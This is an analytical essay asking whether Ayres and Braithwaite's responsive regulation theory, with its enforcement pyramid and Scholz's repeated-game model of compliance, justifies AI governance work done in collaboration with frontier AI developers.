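# Responsive Regulation as a Defense of Working with Frontier AI Developers

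## The charge of accommodation and the defense from regulation theory

Responsive regulation is a theory of how governments can get businesses to obey rules. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that a regulator should begin with persuasion, turn to harsher measures when a firm fails to comply, and give public interest groups the means to watch both the regulator and the firm. Many of the book's examples come from Braithwaite's fieldwork on coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes.

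Many people in AI governance, the field of research and policy on how societies should control AI, work closely with the leading AI companies. They test the companies' models, write papers with their staff and sometimes take company money. Critics say that such work accommodates the companies when it ought to constrain them. The theory of responsive regulation offers defenders one possible answer.

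### The charge

Gabriel Alfour planned the campaign of ControlAI, a group that briefs British lawmakers on the risk of human extinction from AI and asks them to support binding regulation. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), Alfour wrote that many think tanks almost never mention extinction plainly to policymakers because they want to seem respectable. Alfour argued that the safety community has favored approaches that "avoid alienating friends in a community that is intertwined with AI companies". Alfour does not allege a plot. People worried about AI can join a company's safety team, an organization that tests models or a think tank, and donors can fund any of these, without anyone having to tell a lawmaker about extinction. As evidence that a blunter approach works, Alfour reported that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers in little more than a year and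 that 112 had backed its campaign. A commenter under the post counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112, and saw no proof that the campaign had done more good than work on testing models.

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, announced a move to the AI company Anthropic. Carlsmith explained the decision at length, while granting a significant probability that technology of the kind Anthropic builds would destroy humanity's future. *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, a profile in the magazine Foom, recounts that Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US to seek a halt to AI development, replied with one word, "Sellout." Elmore also called Carlsmith's explanation "grade A cope".

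*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) makes a more elaborate, academic version of the charge. It starts from the legal scholar Tim Wu's idea that firms can reduce the burden of law by avoiding it or by changing it, and it counts safety evaluations, which test what a model can do, as a way of changing it. Developers present these tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments, under which a company promises certain safeguards if a test finds a certain capability. The same developers describe the science of testing as young and give that as a reason for lawmakers to hold back. Research meant to mature the science then lends authority to the voluntary commitments. Yew and Judge quote a 2024 letter on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the "nascency" of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively,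 too early".

According to Yew and Judge, governments and universities help to keep this going. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help pay for a fund that gives grants to independent safety researchers, and the UK government's AI Security Institute often keeps its test results private. Yew and Judge do not argue that evaluations are useless as protection. Their quotations show that companies have argued against prescriptive law on the grounds that the field is young, but do not show how much law would have passed without that argument.

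*EA as a Moloch Nobody Chose*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines the influence of money from Anthropic's staff and its co-founders, who have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity. The post expects these donors, who share friends, information and a financial interest, to favor "governance frameworks that legitimize" the company's approach without anyone telling them to. It grants that growing support from governments and older foundations might prevent this. As a test, it predicts that within five years, money from Anthropic shares will exceed 40% of the funding of AI safety nonprofits, and groups that recommend binding limits will see below-average growth in their funds. It is too early to check. Developers' money also goes to people who want more regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group backing congressional candidates who favor safety rules, according to Bloomberg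 Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), while a rival fund planned to spend $125 million on candidates who prefer lighter regulation.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence of how widely experts share these worries. It draws on 17 interviews with AI policy specialists, held early that year, and the researchers approached nobody then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence. One said that announcements such as the companies' own safety policies in effect set the agenda for regulation. In ten interviews, experts named influence over academia through research funding, computing power and jobs. For example, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the seventeen people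 who wrote an article calling for evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed industry affiliations, one of them as Meta's vice president of AI research. Still, most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that companies had already captured US policy.

The critics object to different things, from people staying silent about extinction to people changing employers, but they all believe that developers would face tighter limits if those people had kept their distance and pressed for binding rules. Although this belief is hard to prove or refute, any defense of collaboration has to answer it.

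### Frontier developers, regulators and information

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The dangerous capabilities might include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, or escaping human control through deception. The definition includes models that only could have such capabilities because nobody can reliably predict which models will. A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would instead regulate large developers as companies, without trying to define which models or uses the law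 covers.

Anderljung and colleagues included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as people from universities and think tanks, though not every author endorsed every claim in their paper. They call industry self-regulation an important first step that is unlikely to be enough, and discuss penalties and licenses for frontier models. So people who work with developers can recommend constraints on them, at least in writing.

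A regulator sets requirements for firms, checks whether firms meet them and responds when they do not. In the United States, Congress passes broad statutes and federal agencies write specific rules under them after public comment. No single federal body yet does all of this for frontier AI. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is to review models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. An executive order of June 2026 created a framework under which companies share models with federal evaluators, but a Hoover Institution paper describes it as voluntary. An office that sees models only when companies agree to show them is at most a would-be regulator. The same paper notes that state-level obligations on frontier developers took effect in 2026.

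Regulators depend on developers because the companies hold much of the information regulators need. Anderljung and colleagues stress that dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly and escape notice, so a regulator needs to see how a company develops a model as well as the finished product. They suggest disclosure duties, monitoring and protection for whistleblowers. Companies have some discretion over what they reveal. Experts told Wei and colleagues that OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about earlier models, and that firms say little about their training data. A former congressional staffer compared arguing with AI companies over technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows better and can produce more easily. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) adds that technology companies employ large teams of researchers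 who have no obligation to share their findings. Companies are also prominent in the published literature. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts more citations for Google DeepMind's general research on generative AI than for that of the top four academic institutions combined.

Regulators' dependence on companies for information has limits. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US regulatory proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence overall, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. This suggests that regulators can get published research from many kinds of organizations. But the study counted citations, which are mostly to publicly available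 sources, so it has little bearing on test results and training records that a company keeps private. To get those, a regulator must either compel the company or win its cooperation.

### Deterrence and compliance

Officials and scholars argued over that choice long before it came up in AI. In 1980, the sociologist Albert Reiss labeled the two positions deterrence and compliance. Supporters of deterrence think companies obey the law only when they face tough sanctions, while supporters of compliance think gentle persuasion works.

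Ayres and Braithwaite report on page 20 that most regulators at the time leaned toward compliance, while most scholars of regulation leaned toward deterrence. Many of the scholars saw the regulators' mildness as a sign of capture, and the regulators tended to reply that academics had no idea how to get results in the real world. The current dispute over AI governance is much the same, except that campaigners have joined the academics on the deterrence side.

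Ayres and Braithwaite criticized both positions. Firms that care chiefly about profit will exploit a regulator who only persuades. A regulator who mostly punishes spends money on litigation that could have paid for monitoring; the book's example is a mining inspectorate whose staff spend more time in court than in mines. An industry that is constantly punished also learns to resist. Firms look for loopholes, officials write more specific rules to close them, and firms then look for new loopholes.

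A further harm falls on people who meant to comply anyway. For the fieldwork described on pages 22 to 25 of the book, Braithwaite interviewed executives and observed inspections. Even where authorities never prosecuted nursing homes, profit-making homes often agreed to expensive changes when an inspector asked. Managers explained that it was the law, or that the change was best for the residents. One administrator complained bitterly about a different agency whose inspectors always assumed the worst. Ayres and Braithwaite also note that executives' talk of responsibility quite often came to nothing. They think the useful question is when to punish and when to persuade, because the same manager may act from profit on one occasion and from duty on another, and a policy designed for only one of these motives will work badly.

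### The defense

Someone who wants to justify working with frontier developers can build on this. The argument has four premises:

1. Relying mainly on punishment works worse than cooperation backed by punishment.
2. Cooperation of this kind is stable under conditions that one can name.
3. Outside scrutiny can keep it from becoming capture.
4. Frontier AI meets those conditions, or governments and others can change matters so that it does.

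The conclusion is that collaboration can constrain developers.

Ayres and Braithwaite favor cooperation backed by punishment, with a ranked set of sanctions that they call an enforcement pyramid. They do not support cooperation alone, though the comparison in the opening premise is easy to misread that way. Critics of voluntary safety commitments could cite their statement on page 19 that firms motivated by economic rationality will exploit a strategy based totally on persuasion and self-regulation.

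The argument that cooperation can be stable draws on the political scientist John Scholz, who in 1984 modeled regulation as a repeated game between a firm and an agency. Under certain assumptions, the agency does best with tit-for-tat, which means holding back while the firm complies, punishing it when it cheats, and forgiving it when it returns to compliance. This strategy requires that the agency can detect cheating and punish it.

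Ayres and Braithwaite saw that officials who cooperate with an industry, as their theory advises, may come to serve it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources, all present in AI, as factors that make this more likely. Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is to add outside scrutiny through tripartism, which gives public interest groups a place in the regulatory process. Braithwaite has since argued more starkly that without some third party, regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power".

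The premise about frontier AI has no basis in the 1992 book and needs its own evidence. It also contains two claims, that the conditions already hold and that they could hold in the future. If they already hold, the theory supports collaboration as people practice it today. If they do not hold yet but could, it supports collaboration only alongside work to create them, such as giving a regulator real sanctions or outside groups real access.

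The defense is therefore conditional. Ayres and Braithwaite say that the best strategy depends on context, regulatory culture and history, and they disclaim universal solutions. If one of the premises fails, responsive regulation would no longer justify collaboration, though collaboration might still be worthwhile for some other reason.

Responsive regulation is also a theory about regulators. Its main actors are a state agency that can punish, a firm that can cheat, and citizen groups that watch them both. University researchers and think tanks have no power to fine anyone, so a defense of the agency applies to them only by extension, perhaps because they advise it or do some of its monitoring. The theory comes close to addressing Yew and Judge's concern about government institutes that test models in partnership with companies, but Elmore's complaint about a man who left a grantmaker to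 work for a developer is well outside its scope.

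## The enforcement pyramid and the case for persuasion first

The defense begins with the claim that cooperation backed by punishment works better than relying mainly on punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite support this claim by proposing how an agency should arrange its sanctions and explaining why companies obey the law.

### Two pyramids

The example of an enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite give on pages 35 and 36 has six levels. Suppose an inspector finds that a nursing home has too few staff at night:

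1. Persuasion. The inspector explains the problem and tries to talk the managers into fixing it.
2. Warning letter. If nothing changes, the agency puts the breach in writing.
3. Civil penalty. The home has to pay money.
4. Criminal prosecution. The authorities seek a conviction.
5. Suspension. The agency closes the home or suspends its license for a time.
6. Revocation. The home loses its license for good.

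The agency moves up a level when the one below has failed, and relents when the firm reforms. In the book's drawing of the pyramid, the area of each layer shows its share of enforcement activity. The base is wide because most of the work is persuasion, and the tip is narrow because few firms lose a license. Ayres and Braithwaite care more about this shape than about the particular sanctions. They think the sanctions in their example might suit workplace safety, the environment or nursing homes, but not banking.

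A second pyramid, on pages 38 and 39, applies to a whole industry. The base is self-regulation, in which the state agrees on a goal with the industry and lets firms decide how to reach it. Since firms may exploit that freedom, the next level is enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules and the state approves and enforces them. The third level is command regulation with discretionary punishment, in which the state sets the rules and officials decide when to punish a breach. The top is command regulation with nondiscretionary punishment, in which officials must punish any breach. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this last step to an army burning the bridges behind it so that the enemy knows the army cannot retreat.

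Each step up gives the state more power to enforce, but makes regulation more rigid and more hostile. Industries therefore have a reason to make the lower levels work, and trade associations may discipline members whose conduct could bring harsher rules on everyone. The voluntary safety commitments of frontier developers would sit at the base of this second pyramid. Ayres and Braithwaite would recommend these commitments only if the state had made clear that it would move up the pyramid when they failed.

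### Mixed motives

The case for trying persuasion first rests on the mixture of motives Braithwaite found in his fieldwork. Nursing home managers differed in how they ranked money and care (pages 27 to 30). Some met a minimum standard of care first and then pursued profit. Others, including many at church and charitable homes, gave the best care they could until the money ran out. Even a low minimum standard could limit the pursuit of profit. The owners of two rather grim homes, for example, kept residents who could no longer pay, at a substantial loss.

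An inspector often cannot tell in advance which kind of manager they are dealing with. The agency loses little by trying persuasion first, and if that fails, it can turn to punishment with a better claim to be acting fairly. Punishing first brings the litigation, loopholes and resentment described earlier. Frontier AI also changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, and Ayres and Braithwaite write on page 26 that regulators have to rely heavily on persuasion in such industries anyway.

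Persuasion also brings in information. According to page 34, friendly inspectors learn much more than those who behave like tough law enforcers. Nursing home inspections in the United States and Australia rarely passed without a useful tip from a member of staff. Safety directors at coal mines would take an inspector aside and point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix. The agency could then use what one person said to punish another. Informers came forward partly because they thought it right and partly because they feared punishment themselves, so an agency that never punished would probably hear less. A regulator of frontier AI needs facts that only the companies hold, so it would have the same reasons to be friendly and to keep some penalties available.

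Regulators can try persuasion even after a serious wrong, as Australia's Trade Practices Commission did in an insurance scandal of the early 1990s. *Responsive Excellence* (Braithwaite 2015) recounts how insurers had misled customers into buying policies, some useless, with the worst abuses in 22 remote Aboriginal communities. The Commission did not prosecute the first company, Colonial Mutual Life. Instead, top managers from the insurers spent days in the communities, meeting the victims. Colonial Mutual compensated 2,000 policyholders, paid for a consumer education fund and dismissed 80 officers and agents.

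Braithwaite, who sat on the commission, had argued for criminal charges and now considers that a mistake. At best, a court would have fined the company a fraction of what it paid out, and at worst, lawyers would have humiliated witnesses who could not read and had kept no copy of their policies. A case against AMP, a larger insurer, then allowed tougher enforcement because the victims included police officers, who were outstanding witnesses. This is an insider's account of one scandal, and nobody can know how a prosecution would have ended.

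Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that persuasion needs a threat behind it, citing an estimate from the Second World War. Chester Bowles concluded from experience at the US Office of Price Administration that 20% of firms would comply unconditionally with any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The remaining 75% were also likely to comply, but only if the threat of punishing the dishonest 5% was credible. If those figures are right, an agency that stopped punishing firms could see the 75% break the rules as well as the 5%. The estimate is one official's judgment about wartime price controls, however, and such percentages mean little in an industry with only a handful of leading firms, where a single evader could do great harm.

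Persuasion does not always work as a first step, and page 30 of the book describes two exceptions. A firm that cares only about profit and expects to meet the regulator just once will cheat. Some managers also respond to neither duty nor money. Some regulators told Braithwaite of nursing home owners who so resented government orders that they let themselves go out of business rather than obey. Fines are useless against such people. Suspension and revocation still work, because they stop a firm from doing harm whether or not it responds to incentives.

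### Why one drastic sanction can deter less

Ayres and Braithwaite argue on page 36 that a regulator with only one severe sanction is often weak. If its only real power is to take a television station off the air, the broadcaster knows that politicians and the public will accept that response only to the most extraordinary offenses.

For example, suppose a license is worth $100 million to a firm, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the regulator will dare to revoke it for a given offense. The expected cost of the offense is $100,000. If the regulator would instead impose a $500,000 fine half the time, the expected cost is $250,000, so the smaller sanction deters more. An AI regulator whose only power was to ban a model outright would face the same difficulty.

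The book's illustration has five offenses, A to E, in rising order of seriousness, and a law that provides only two punishments. The public considers those punishments suitable for C and D. They are too harsh for A and B, so the regulator cannot punish those offenses at all, and too lenient for E, so a firm that commits it may still profit after being punished. Adding at least three more sanctions, to suit A, B and E, would let the regulator answer each worse offense with a heavier penalty.

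A graded range also removes a firm's incentive to delay. When an agency negotiates over compliance, a firm can gain by holding out, because bargaining postpones its costs and may win concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite take this point from a 1985 model by Langbein and Kerwin, which they treat as a serious problem for simple tit-for-tat. They respond by proposing that each refusal bring heavier penalties and more frequent inspections.

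### The benign big gun

Ayres and Braithwaite also want the sanctions at the top of the pyramid to be severe. They call an agency a "benign big gun" if it speaks softly while holding enormous powers. The idea came from a statistical study in which Braithwaite and colleagues sorted 96 Australian regulatory agencies by how they enforced the law. The agencies in one group had great powers but rarely or never used them, and they rarely prosecuted anyone. The Reserve Bank could take over banks and seize gold, the Broadcasting Tribunal could revoke licenses, and oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig.

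From this, Ayres and Braithwaite hypothesized that the more severe an agency's heaviest sanction, the more of its work it can do by persuasion. They admit on page 40 that they could not measure from the data how well the 96 agencies achieved their goals. The study therefore shows that some agencies with strong powers regulated gently, but not that companies complied as a result. Agencies might also leave their powers unused because they had grown too close to their industries.

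Firms' beliefs about an agency may matter more than its actual powers. Keith Hawkins studied British water pollution inspectors, who could threaten only tiny fines. They made up for this by stressing the humiliation of a court appearance and acting as if each step toward it were inevitable. Ayres and Braithwaite wonder on page 45 whether such a bluff could last long in a country as litigious as the United States.

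The advice to keep threats in the background also draws on psychology. Ayres and Braithwaite describe what they call the minimal sufficiency principle: people are more likely to keep complying of their own accord when the pressure on them is weaker and less noticeable. They quote a review of more than 50 studies, which found that rewards, surveillance and deadlines could reduce people's motivation once the incentive was gone, particularly when people felt controlled by them. A regulator should therefore escalate only as far as it must. The book's example of what to avoid is the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, whose inspectors constantly imposed petty fines with no serious threat behind them. Much of the psychological research involved children and college students, so it is uncertain how well it applies to companies.

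Braithwaite has since qualified the idea that tough sanctions at the top of the pyramid push regulation down to persuasion. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (Braithwaite 2014) argues that violence at the top of a pyramid can be counterproductive. In an interview with The Regulatory Review, *Balancing Punishment and Persuasion*, Braithwaite said that the frequency of criminal prosecutions appears to be a weak predictor of compliance. Braithwaite still thinks prosecutions make a critical contribution when they lead to more careful discussion lower in the pyramid.

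### Light-touch, risk-based and automatic approaches

Light-touch regulation resembles the base of the pyramid in leaving much to firms and preferring advice to penalties. But under the pyramid, a regulator can escalate to penalties when a firm ignores the advice. Ayres and Braithwaite warn on page 39 that cutting off the tops of the pyramids, where the most severe penalties are, would reduce the prospects for self-regulation and persuasion.

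Risk-based regulation is mainly a way of deciding which firms to examine. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) describes it as directing inspection and enforcement toward the firms that pose the greatest risk to the regulator's objectives. The regulator estimates how likely each firm is to break the rules and how much that would matter. British value-added tax inspectors, for example, used to visit businesses routinely, whatever their record, but later began to rate them by risk. *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) reports that regulators in several countries were developing such strategies by 2010. An enforcement pyramid helps an agency decide how hard to press a firm that has failed to comply, and an agency can use both.

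Baldwin and Black warn that risk-based systems concentrate on familiar risks and can neglect small ones that add up. Braithwaite makes a similar complaint about the FBI. In 2004 the bureau publicly reported an epidemic of mortgage fraud, but its leaders gave the many small frauds less attention than cases that promised long prison sentences. Meanwhile, Wall Street packaged the loans and sold them on. Braithwaite concludes that for an excellent regulator, looking for chances to transform an industry matters more than responding to risk.

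An automatic penalty scale ties the response to the offense or to some measurable event. Baldwin and Black cite a US banking law that prescribes what the regulator should do when a bank's capital reaches particular levels. Under an enforcement pyramid, the same breach may lead to a conversation with one firm and the prosecution of another, depending on how each reacts. The legal scholar Karen Yeung objects that this can be disproportionate, since a firm that causes widespread harm may escape lightly if it cooperates, while one that commits a minor breach may be punished severely if it doesn't. Ayres and Braithwaite do include automatic punishment as a last resort, at the top of the industry pyramid.

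### Criticism and Braithwaite's replies

The pyramid became much better known than the rest of the theory. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)*, a 2020 overview, attributes the book's success to its timing, its practical examples, and its offer of a way out of a stalled debate over deregulation. Mascini's less flattering account, *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (2013), suggests that the pyramid appealed to regulators because it endorsed the professional autonomy they wanted, and to scholars because it offered a practical way to improve regulation at a time when the dominant reflex was to keep politics out of regulating capitalist economies. Mascini objects that the literature largely reduced responsive regulation to the pyramid and neglected the questions of value at the center of the book.

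Many of those questions are about power. Ayres and Braithwaite follow a republican tradition in political theory, unrelated to the US party, in which freedom means the absence of domination. On page 18 they call for a state that gives powerless groups the right to take part in decisions and the resources to do so. Someone who borrows only the pyramid to defend working with AI developers takes the advice to start gently without this demand.

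In *Relational republican regulation* (2013), a reply in the same journal issue, Braithwaite largely agreed with the criticism and accepted that the republican elements had not been prominent enough in later writing. Braithwaite also argued that regulation tends toward tyranny unless it is explicitly committed to reducing domination, and that the heart of the theory is making regulation more relational when it counts. On a website summarizing the theory, Braithwaite describes flexible listening as more fundamental than the pyramid.

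Baldwin and Black regard the pyramid as a considerable advance, but doubt that agencies can often use it as intended. They drew on 50 interviews in 2005 at Defra, the UK's environment and food department. In sea fishing, Defra could inspect only a very small proportion of vessels and could not determine how many offenses it missed. A regulator cannot respond to a breach it does not detect, which is also a danger in AI. Defra, local authorities and the police all dealt with illegal waste dumping, and Baldwin and Black argue that when several bodies share enforcement, a firm may not know whose demands to follow. Agencies may also lack the money, legal powers or political support to escalate, and some firms care more about their competitors than about their regulator.

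Baldwin and Black's alternative, "really responsive" regulation, asks a regulator to respond to five things besides a firm's compliance:

- the firm's own attitudes and culture
- the institutions surrounding the regulator
- the different assumptions behind its various tools
- evidence of how well its own system is performing
- changes in any of these.

This would cover much that the simple pyramid leaves out. It would also mean a lot more work for agencies that are already short of staff, and Baldwin and Black themselves raise the concern that it may be too much to put into practice.

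Braithwaite had revised the theory on some of these points before Baldwin and Black's article appeared. They report that by 2002 he still recommended starting with negotiation but wanted the next step to depend on the kind of firm. Virtuous firms would get further negotiation aimed at repairing the harm, calculating firms would face deterrence, and incompetent or irrational firms would lose the ability to operate. Baldwin and Black see this as a fundamental break with the game theory behind tit-for-tat, which assumes a rational firm.

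In *Responsive regulation and developing economies*, Braithwaite (2005) concedes that the theory needs a big stick at the top of the pyramid, which is expensive for a weak agency. Braithwaite proposes a pyramid of "networked escalation," in which a weak regulator draws on the strengths of nongovernmental organizations and other businesses. The paper also adds a pyramid of supports, which encourages leading firms to raise their standards and then pull the laggards up. Kolieb, in *When to Punish, When to Persuade and When to Reward*, similarly proposes a "regulatory diamond" that covers both compliance and encouraging firms to go beyond it.

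These changes do less to answer another of Baldwin and Black's objections, that an agency controlling a potentially catastrophic risk may have to go straight to the upper levels. The force of this objection depends largely on how strictly one interprets the advice to begin at the bottom. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes a model in which enforcement always starts there. Braithwaite's website calls it a presumption, and regulators can set a presumption aside when the first offense might be a disaster.

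## When opening with cooperation is stable and when it is too dangerous

Starting with persuasion is safe only if firms do not take advantage of it. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, asked when a firm that cares only about its own costs would still comply with a lenient agency, and gave conditions precise enough to put numbers into. A company racing to build the most capable AI model could fail to meet these conditions.

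### Scholz's pollution game

Scholz based the game on two pollution cases in California. In one district, a firm and the local agency cooperated. The law required a scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gases, but the firm changed its production process instead and cut hydrocarbon emissions by more than the scrubber would have, for considerably less money. In another district, a firm fought a similar rule. The litigation blocked its modernization program for several years, and the firm then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it as little as it could.

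Scholz roughly estimated the payoffs for these two outcomes and invented payoffs for two more, one where a firm deceives a lenient agency and one where an agency is harsh with a cooperative firm. The firm's payoff is its yearly cost, and the agency's is the pollution removed each year.

| | Agency is lenient | Agency enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | Firm −$2 million; agency 100 tons | Firm −$4 million; agency 125 tons |
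| **Firm evades** | Firm −$1 million; agency 50 tons | Firm −$3 million; agency 75 tons |

A complying firm does worst under strict enforcement because it pays for most of its new process and then also has to pay for the scrubber. In the friendly case, both sides feared being cheated. The firm reported its progress in formal letters, but the agency would discuss it only unofficially, by phone.

If the firm and the agency meet only once, each does better by being hostile. Evasion saves the firm $1 million whether or not the agency enforces strictly, and strict enforcement removes 25 more tons whether or not the firm evades. They therefore end up in a legal battle that removes 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, though both would prefer to remove 100 tons for $2 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

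### The value of another round

Now suppose the game repeats and the agency plays tit-for-tat, so it is lenient in the first round and then treats the firm according to what the firm did in the previous round. The firm's four payoffs are conventionally called temptation (T = −1), reward (R = −2), punishment (P = −3) and sucker (S = −4). The firm weighs future payoffs using its discount parameter, δ, which is ordinary financial discounting multiplied by the chance it sees of another round.

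The firm can compare three plans:

- Always comply. It gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total.
- Always evade. It gets T once and P ever after, worth T + δP/(1 − δ).
- Alternate between evading and complying. It gets T, then S, then T again, worth (T + δS)/(1 − δ²).

Complying beats constant evasion if δ is greater than (T − R)/(T − P), and it beats alternating between evasion and compliance if δ is greater than (T − R)/(R − S). Robert Axelrod, the political scientist whose work on repeated games Scholz adapted, showed that if neither of these plans beats compliance, no other plan does. The numerator of both fractions, T − R, is what the firm gains by cheating once, so the greater the temptation, the more patient the firm must be to comply. With Scholz's figures, both fractions equal 0.5, so the firm complies if δ is above that.

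Scholz thought δ would be well above 0.5 for most industrial firms. Financial experts put the cost of capital for an average industrial corporation at 18% to 20%, which Scholz translated into a δ of about 0.8. At that value, complying forever costs the firm $10 million in present value, alternating costs $11.7 million and constant evasion costs $13 million. A firm that has already cheated can restore cooperation by complying for one round under strict enforcement, at a cost of $4 million, after which the agency relents. This is also worthwhile if δ is above 0.5. The same threshold applies to the agency, which is tempted to demand the scrubber from a firm that has already cooperated. Capture, in this model, is a change in the agency's payoffs that makes it less willing to punish.

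Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, an earlier version of a chapter in their book, point out that less profitable patterns are then stable too, but they assume the players will settle on the most profitable pattern.

Scholz also cites laboratory experiments and Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which tit-for-tat consistently did better than the other strategies game theorists submitted. Those matches lasted about 200 rounds, whereas a developer that expects the important part of its industry's history to be over within a few releases is playing a much shorter game.

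### Racing

Suppose a developer's financial discount factor is 0.95 and it believes there is a 0.9 chance of another round. Its δ, the product of the two, is 0.855, and with Scholz's payoffs it complies. If the law, the agency and the penalties stay the same but the developer comes to believe the chance is only 0.5, its δ falls to 0.475. Constant evasion then costs it $3.71 million in present value and compliance costs $3.81 million, so it cheats.

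A developer might believe this if it thought its next model could settle the race, perhaps by giving it a lead that no rival could close. Even a false belief could have this effect, because δ depends on the chance the firm perceives. Scholz made a similar prediction about firms close to bankruptcy, which care little about future rewards, and cited research by Scholz and Rhee that found firms were most likely to break the law when they were falling behind their peers. Firms also react to changes before they happen, so a developer that expects the regulator to lose its powers in two years may stop cooperating well before then.

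Racing also makes cheating more attractive. Suppose that skipping safety work gets a model out sooner, and that the extra revenue reduces the cost of evasion from $1 million to $0.2 million. The threshold for constant evasion rises from 0.5 to 0.64, and the threshold for alternating rises to 0.9. Even the patient developer, with its δ of 0.855, would now do better by cheating, accepting its punishment and cheating again. If evasion cost nothing, the threshold would be 1, and no firm would be patient enough. In Scholz's figures, evasion is the cheapest of four expenses, but if a developer could make a profit by being first, no amount of patience would keep it from cheating.

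According to *Tripartism*, many agencies have no wish to turn on a cooperative firm, and in those cases only the condition on constant evasion matters. The threshold for the racing developer would then be 0.64 instead of 0.9. This seems too low, because Scholz derived both conditions from the firm's payoffs alone, and a firm can alternate between cheating and complying whatever the agency would like to do.

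### Late detection

In the game so far, the agency learns of each evasion by the end of the round. Scholz treated slower detection as a longer round. If a firm's δ is 0.8 for one year and the agency takes two years to be sure what the firm did, δ for the round is 0.8², or 0.64. If the agency never finds out, the firm does better by evading.

The same game yields a more general formula, though neither Scholz nor Ayres and Braithwaite give it. Suppose the agency discovers each evasion only after k rounds. A firm that always evades then collects the temptation payoff k times before its first punishment. It has no reason to do this as long as δ to the power k is at least (T − R)/(T − P). With Scholz's original payoffs and a delay of four rounds, δ must be about 0.84. The patient developer at 0.855 would just pass, but it would fail if detection took five rounds. Replacing δ with δ to the power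 k in the condition on alternating gives the figures for a racing firm:

| Cost of evading to the firm | Evasion found after | δ must be at least about |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 round | 0.5 |
| $1 million | 4 rounds | 0.84 |
| $0.2 million | 1 round | 0.9 |
| $0.2 million | 4 rounds | 0.97 |

Nobody has measured the equivalent payoffs for an AI developer, so these figures show only the direction and rough strength of each effect. The length of a round is also uncertain. If a round is the time between major releases, and a developer has one every three months, a four-round delay lasts a year.

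### What a regulator can change

An agency can lower the thresholds. In Scholz's second example, about workplace safety, the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.23 if the agency lets cooperative firms use methods that are 10% cheaper. A schedule of lighter sanctions for firms that comply has almost the same effect. Demanding a higher standard of compliance raises the threshold, so an agency that demands too much may get less compliance than one that demands a moderate amount.

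According to one of Scholz's results, if the agency gets better at monitoring cooperative firms but no better at monitoring evasive ones, the threshold in this example can rise from 0.67 to 0.92, because being left alone is one of the rewards of cooperating. Voluntary testing of AI models carries this risk, since evaluators examine the developers that submit their models and learn little about those that do not. To keep cooperation worthwhile, a regulator would have to watch uncooperative developers at least as closely as cooperative ones.

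Larger penalties can offset the effects of racing. If strict enforcement cost the racing firm an extra $2 million per round, the threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.45. Even the developer that sees only a 0.5 chance of another round would then comply, provided it believed a regulator would still be there to impose the penalty. An agency could also punish each evasion for several rounds. Ayres and Braithwaite consider this on pages 42 and 43 and reject it for governments, because punishing firms that have resumed complying would damage the state's legitimacy and so reduce voluntary compliance. Extra rounds of punishment would also do little to restrain a developer that doubts there will be many more rounds.

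The small number of frontier developers helps keep cooperation stable. Scholz expected cooperation to be harder where agencies rarely meet the firms they regulate. By the figures Scholz quoted, OSHA had 1,515 sites for every inspector, while a food division of the Food and Drug Administration, which had a more cooperative reputation, had 77. A regulator with few companies to oversee could inspect them often if it had the staff and the right to do so.

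Differences among companies make the regulator's task harder. A standard that keeps the average firm cooperating will not work on one that is unusually impatient or tempted to cheat. Scholz's ideal agency would group similar firms and treat each group differently, but OSHA faced serious political and legal problems when it singled out particular industries. Losing the cooperation of one firm in twenty may be tolerable in pollution control, but a single impatient frontier AI developer could cause the harm that regulation is meant to prevent.

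### Single encounters and irrational firms

Scholz's model explains the two exceptions that Ayres and Braithwaite concede. A firm that expects to meet the regulator only once has a δ of zero, so the agency's later actions can't affect it. The book's example is a person who breaks customs rules in a foreign country. Ayres and Braithwaite add on page 30 that a state can afford to punish everyone in such cases only for the most serious offenses. For lesser offenses, the state may still do better to rely on people who want to obey the law.

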